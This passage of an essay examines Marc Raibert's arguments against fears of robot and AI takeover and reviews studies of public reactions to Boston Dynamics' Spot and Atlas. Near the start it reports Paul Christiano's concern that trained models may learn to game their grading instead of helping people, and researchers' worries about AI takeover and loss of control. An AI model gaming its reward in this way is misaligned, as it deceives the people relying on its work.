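Some leading AI researchers now hold almost the opposite view to his. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. Both men could be wrong, but contrary to what Raibert supposed, they don't simply assume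 that intelligence is threatening. Christiano worries that because training rewards models for high scores, they may learn to game the grading instead of helping people.

Raibert replied to Fridman by comparing the fear of superintelligence to a scene in the film *Oppenheimer*, in which physicists wonder whether the first nuclear explosion will set off a reaction that consumes the whole Earth. "I guess it's possible," he said, but he didn't think it was worth worrying about.

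The history behind the scene weakens his argument. Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others worked through the physics before anyone tested one. They found that the burning air would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread. The fear was unfounded, but the physicists had good reason to be confident because they had taken it seriously enough to check. AI researchers have no comparable calculation showing that a much more intelligent system would stay under control.

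### Cars and one-year-olds

Raibert's broadest argument is that every technology brings both opportunity and risk. On the podcast, he gave the example of cars, which pollute and, by his figure, kill about 1.25 million people a year. He still considers them a boon to humankind. He thinks engineers can solve these problems, and that cars are already becoming safer and, in some cases, cleaner.

Cars are a good comparison for most of the harm robots are likely to do. A heavy machine may fall on someone or crush a hand, and the maker can investigate, change the design and try again. Roads became safer this way, through seat belts, crash tests and laws, which people introduced because they worried about crashes. The comparison therefore supports both building robots and worrying about them.

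This argument works much less well for a takeover. A car crash kills a few people, and everyone else can learn from it. If machines took control permanently, nobody would be able to fix the problem. A society can accept many small losses and still refuse a small chance of one it can't recover from. What chance would be small enough to accept is a matter of judgement, and Raibert gave no estimate.

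He made a similar argument to TIME, using a child as the example instead of a car. He said nobody would refuse to teach a one-year-old "because of all of the horrible things they might one day do". He thinks AI is at the toddler stage and that people should encourage it to grow.

But parents can choose something between teaching a toddler everything and teaching it nothing. They put the knives out of reach and allow more freedom as the child shows better judgement. They also know roughly how children turn out, because they were children themselves. People don't have that experience with AI, which can also develop much faster than a child. The analogy is a fair reply to people who want to stop all research, but a much weaker one to people who want slower research or more testing.

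The toddler comparison is also hard to reconcile with the toaster comparison in the same profile. A toaster is safe because it will never be anything else. If AI is like a toddler, it will grow up, so its present stupidity doesn't guarantee that it will be safe later.

Raibert rejected the idea that AI would unleash a power people couldn't control, but he didn't dismiss every concern about it. He told TIME that he was assembling a team to work on AI ethics, and he acknowledged that robots may take over work that people do now, though this did not deter him.

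### When people give the orders

In 2019 Raibert said that Boston Dynamics would "probably" have military customers, but would forbid anyone, including them, to use Spot to harm people. By 2023, according to TIME, the company's doglike robots were acting as sentries at military bases and investigating suspicious packages.

Raibert's arguments about takeover don't address the risk of people using robots to do harm, and his argument about obedience adds to that concern. If robots do whatever people tell them, they won't rebel, but they will also carry out harmful orders. Protection then depends on who can buy a robot, what the contract forbids and whether anyone enforces it.

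The art collective MSCHF tested the company's ban in February 2021 with an event called "Spot's Rampage". The group mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let people online take turns steering the robot and firing the gun inside a mock art gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the plan beforehand, saying it objected to any portrayal of its technology that promoted violence, harm or intimidation.

The people at the controls decided where every paintball went, so the stunt showed nothing about robots acting on their own. It did show that a seller's rules have limits, and the industry's 2022 pledge against weaponising robots would show the same. An oil company that relies on the maker for repairs and software updates has a strong reason to respect the terms of sale, but an art collective that needs its robot for one event has much less.

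## Do the videos frighten people, and does handling a robot change that?

Raibert doubted that the fear was genuine. In May 2018, he told engineers at a conference in Boston that many headlines called his robots scary, but plenty of YouTube viewers liked them. AP's *Boston Dynamics' scary robot videos* quotes him as asking, "Are people really afraid?" He wondered whether they were choosing to be scared, as people do at a horror film.

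The company's figure of at least 95 percent likes doesn't show whether the videos frighten people, because people also like films that frighten them. It also leaves out viewers who pressed neither button and people who chose not to watch. Researchers have to ask people how the videos affect them, ideally after randomly assigning them what to watch.

### Nearly 89,000 tweets

Written reactions are a little more informative than clicks. Moses and Ford, who study the debate over autonomous weapons, examined 88,970 tweets from 2007 to 2020 about Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots. In their 2021 article for The Conversation, *Is Spot a good dog?*, they judged the response significantly less positive than the company would like. Prominent negative words included "terrifying", "war" and "doomed".

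Even so, software that scores the emotional tone of words rated more tweets positive than negative in most months. The balance depended on what Spot was doing. In February 2018, when the company released the video of one robot holding a door for another, the software rated 35.5 percent of tweets negative and 28 percent positive. In April 2020, when the news was about Spot helping hospitals assess COVID-19 patients, it rated 55.8 percent positive.

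The scores probably overstate how happy the public was, because the software counted sarcastic uses of "great" as praise. Many people also called the robots amazing and terrifying in the same tweet. However, about half of the 300 uses of "doomed" came from people sharing one joking line in an Engadget article about Cheetah, another of the company's robots. This partly supports Raibert's complaint about headlines, but a tweet can't show whether someone who wrote "we're doomed" was worried or just sharing a joke.

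Moses and Ford thought dismissing the unease would be a mistake. They pointed to the military funding behind the technology and to trials of Spot by New York's police and the French armed forces. They were concerned about who would use the robots and for what purpose. Raibert's comparison to horror films doesn't address that concern.

Other companies' robots also prompt talk of a takeover. Strait, Aguillon and colleagues, in *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots*, found a general fear of a "technology takeover" in comments on 24 YouTube videos of robots such as Honda's Asimo. But people who comment may be more alarmed, or more fond of joking, than people who only watch.

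### One video each

In an online experiment, Küster and colleagues paid 160 people £1 each and showed each person one of five videos, chosen at random. Four showed Spot or Atlas, either performing undisturbed or coping while a person hit or obstructed it. The fifth showed a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Participants then rated how strongly they associated robots with six words: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive.

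On a scale from 1 to 9, discomfort averaged 4.64 after the Spot videos, 4.22 after the Atlas videos and 3.13 after the Roomba video. Both Boston Dynamics robots scored significantly higher than the Roomba. The researchers had expected Atlas to be the most unsettling because it looks the most human, but Spot scored higher. The difference between Spot and Atlas was small, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

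All three averages are below 5, the middle of the scale, so "terrifying" would poorly describe the usual response. "Strange" and "awkward" also counted as much as "scary", and a viewer can find a robot strange without fearing it.

The videos also affected people's hopes for artificial intelligence, which averaged 5.49 on a seven-point scale after the Spot video, 5.31 after Atlas and 4.85 after the Roomba. Spot made people the most uncomfortable but also left them the most hopeful, much like the tweets that mixed wonder with alarm.

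It is less clear whether the videos raised concerns about AI. The paper reports no significant difference in the combined concern score, but the figures it gives, F(2,157) = 3.35 and p = .127, are inconsistent. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and p is the chance of an F at least that large if the videos made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. With this many participants, an F of 3.35 gives a p of about .04, which would be significant. The printed p-value and effect size both fit an F of about 2.1, so the F is probably the misprint, but only the original data could confirm this.

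The researchers also combined the Spot and Atlas videos and compared them with the Roomba on nine statements about AI. Worry about AI displacing jobs was significantly higher with the Spot and Atlas videos (p = .005). Worries about people losing control of powerful AI (p = .053) and about AI killing people through military uses (p = .057) just missed significance. With nine tests, one may look significant by chance, and a strict correction would lower the threshold to about .0056, which the result for jobs only just meets. The best evidence of increased worry is therefore about employment, although Raibert thought people mainly feared robots going rogue.

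The result on loss of control narrowly missed significance, but the groups were small, so the videos may still have affected fear of a robot takeover. A note in the paper gives 40 people per group, but 160 people divided among five videos is 32 each. Every group watched a video, so the experiment can't show whether the Boston Dynamics videos made people uneasy or the Roomba, which participants said they knew better than Atlas, put them at ease. Participants answered straight after watching, so the results don't show how long any effect lasted.

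### Pity without a mind

The same experiment tested whether seeing someone abuse a robot makes it seem more alive. Psychologists study this through mind perception, the extent to which people think something can feel, be aware and plan. In earlier experiments, people attributed more of a mind to a robot, or to a patient in a vegetative state, after someone deliberately harmed them. One explanation is that cruelty seems to require a victim who can feel it.

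Küster and colleagues also expected harm to raise ratings of Spot's and Atlas's minds, but overall it did not. Spot seemed more conscious when nobody was interfering with it. The researchers suggested that viewers were responding to seeing a doglike machine open a door, which they would not expect a dog to do.

Participants attributed very little feeling to either robot. On a seven-point scale covering emotions, desires, fear and personality, Spot averaged 2.06 and Atlas 1.57. They rated the robots higher on planning, remembering and controlling their actions, with averages of 3.76 for Spot and 3.09 for Atlas. These answers count against Raibert's theory that people confuse a humanlike body with emotions and an ego, since Atlas had the more humanlike body but scored lower. They don't rule the theory out, because someone can deny on a questionnaire that a machine has feelings and still flinch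 when it moves.

Pity followed a different pattern. The researchers measured moral patiency, or how much people think something deserves compassion and protection from harm. Participants thought a harmed Atlas deserved more of both than an undisturbed Atlas or a harmed Spot. They also judged hurting Atlas to be more wrong than hurting Spot, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for participants' gender.

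So people can want to protect a robot they believe feels almost nothing. This fits the Reddit user who knew Spot wasn't sentient but still expected to feel guilty about kicking it. It fits the wider outcry of 2015 less well, because harming Spot did not make these participants more protective of it.

However, the clips differed not only in the abuse but also in length, from 46 seconds to 2 minutes 41 seconds, and in what the robots were doing. A better test would show the same robot attempting the same task, with and without the shove.

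### Driving Spot at the mall

In the summer of 2025, Raibert's Robotics and AI Institute (RAI) opened a free exhibit called the Robot Lab in the CambridgeSide mall in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Visitors could see his walking machines from the 1980s and a full-sized Atlas, watch a Spot dance, and drive one themselves. In MassLive's *The robots have taken over this store at a Cambridge mall*, Raibert said it was good for people "to see the bright side" when films and news stories made them worry about robots running amok. He also hoped to interest children in engineering.

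The exhibit was also a study, which Park, Van de Zande and colleagues presented at a conference on human-robot interaction as *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (2026). Drivers sat at a desk outside a small arena and used large, simple buttons to make Spot walk, turn, crouch, sit or tilt its body. Spot stepped over low obstacles and avoided tall ones on its own. Staff helped with the controls and could stop the robot in an emergency. Every few weeks they changed the scenery to represent a factory, a home, a hospital or a disaster scene.

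The researchers analysed answers from 753 people aged eight and over, who drove for a median of 3.5 minutes. Before and after driving, each person rated how comfortable they would feel if they encountered a robot in five settings, and how well the robot would work there. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. These are the averages that Park and colleagues reported:

| Setting | Comfort before | Gain in comfort | Suitability before | Gain in suitability |
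|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | 0.21 | 4.02 | 0.15 |
| Office | 3.66 | 0.19 | 3.41 | 0.29 |
| Outdoors or disaster | 3.42 | 0.46 | 4.20 | 0.08 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | 0.23 | 3.32 | 0.22 |
| Home | 3.31 | 0.21 | 3.23 | 0.33 |

Comfort rose significantly in every setting, most of all outdoors or in disasters. Visitors already thought a robot would be useful there but were much less comfortable about meeting one. The researchers suggested that images of military and police robots might explain the gap, although they didn't test this. Most of the other gains were about a fifth of a point, a small change on a five-point scale. Women's comfort with a robot at home rose from 3.08 to 3.34, still below men's starting score of 3.48.

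Afterwards, 73.9 percent of drivers said they felt excited, 12.2 percent nervous and 4.8 percent scared. The survey didn't ask about these emotions beforehand, so the percentages can't show that driving reduced fear. But a student who worked at the exhibit said in Olin College's *Oliners Help Host Free, Interactive Robot Lab in Cambridge* that he enjoyed watching children and adults who were "nervous at first but then warm up".

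Before driving Spot, people in the study who had seen it only in images or video rated their comfort with factory robots at 4.08, compared with 3.52 among people who had never seen it. The videos may not explain this difference, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to watch them. People who like robots are more likely to look for robot videos, and they may have been comfortable before they saw one. Age could matter too, since children were less comfortable with factory robots than adults were. The survey asked about images and videos separately, but the researchers combined the two in this comparison, so it can't isolate the effect of the videos. People who had seen Spot only on a screen also weren't clearly more comfortable with robots in the other four settings than people who had never seen it.

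### What a few minutes at the controls can show

Participants' average comfort was above the midpoint in all five settings even before they drove Spot, partly because they were volunteers. Of the exhibit's 10,943 visitors, only 840 drove Spot and agreed to take part in the study. Someone who found Spot very frightening could walk past the shop, so the study provides little evidence about the people Raibert most wanted to reassure.

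The study also had no control group, such as visitors who answered the same questions twice without driving a robot, or who watched a video in between. The gains could therefore have come from the driving, the friendly staff, the outing itself or a wish to be polite about a free activity. The institute says visitors especially enjoyed talking to the roboticists, which may have reassured them as much as driving the robot did.

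Three of the five authors worked at Raibert's institute and the other two at MIT. The people who built the exhibit to improve attitudes to robots therefore also helped to judge whether it did, which makes an independent repeat more valuable. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper describes many of the constraints of working in a busy mall.

Nobody followed up with the drivers, so the gains might have faded. The RAI Institute calls lasting change "an open question". In 2019 Michael Perry, Boston Dynamics' head of business development, told Boston.com that customers testing Spot got used to it until it became "part of the wallpaper". That is plausible, but Perry had a commercial interest in saying so, and working beside a robot for weeks is very different from driving one for a few minutes.

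The exhibit's greatest weakness as an answer to fear of a robot takeover is that visitors were in control. Spot went where they drove it and sat when told to, and someone stood by to stop it. People who fear a takeover imagine a robot that doesn't obey and can't be stopped. The survey asked about encountering robots, which is broader than driving one, but not whether people thought robots might escape human control.

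### Meeting a robot that you don't control

People who meet a robot in a corridor usually aren't controlling it. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) tested this situation with 21 volunteers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each volunteer walked past Spot 32 times, either head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide or where two paths crossed. Spot sometimes trotted with its legs extended and arm raised, and sometimes crawled with its legs bent and arm tucked in.

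Participants rated the low, crawling Spot safer than the tall one, at 3.5 against 3.2 on a five-point scale. Several called the tall version intimidating or scary. One said it came up to eye level, though what people took for its face was the gripper on its arm. Another disliked the crouch, which looked like an animal about to pounce. Changing Spot's posture shifted safety ratings about as much as driving Spot raised comfort ratings in most settings at the mall, though the two studies asked different questions.

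People's feelings did not clearly affect how they walked. Hashimoto and colleagues found no significant difference in how close participants came to the two versions of Spot. The mall study recorded only what people said about their comfort, so it can't show whether its drivers would behave differently around a robot.

The Delft researchers expected people who had already met Spot to feel safer with it than people who knew it only from the media. They found the reverse, with average ratings of 3.3 and 3.5 respectively. One group had 11 people and the other had 10, and they were not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence that meeting Spot makes people more wary. Still, some participants said they lost confidence during the trials. One felt less comfortable near Spot after it seemed to stumble, and another found it unpredictable because it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking.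 Boston Dynamics' finished videos usually left out the stumbles, so people who have only watched the videos may expect a steadier robot than the one they meet.

Signs of human control may make people more comfortable around robots. Hashimoto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people had a better experience meeting a robot dog when a person held it on a leash. This fits the idea that the mall visitors relaxed partly because they were controlling the robot.

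People may also judge a humanoid differently from a robot with an obvious job. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, showed 25 people pairs of computer-generated pictures of Seoul streets and asked which looked safer. People chose a street with a humanoid over one without a robot 28 percent of the time. They chose a street with a small delivery robot over one without a robot 59 percent of the time. They chose the humanoid's street more often at night (37 percent) than by day (19 percent), even though some respondents worried about meeting an unfamiliar humanoid in the dark.

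Other respondents worried that the humanoid might malfunction, which is a more immediate risk to a pedestrian than a robot going rogue. The respondents had read that it was there to patrol the street and help people, so they may have viewed it more favourably than someone who met one without an explanation.
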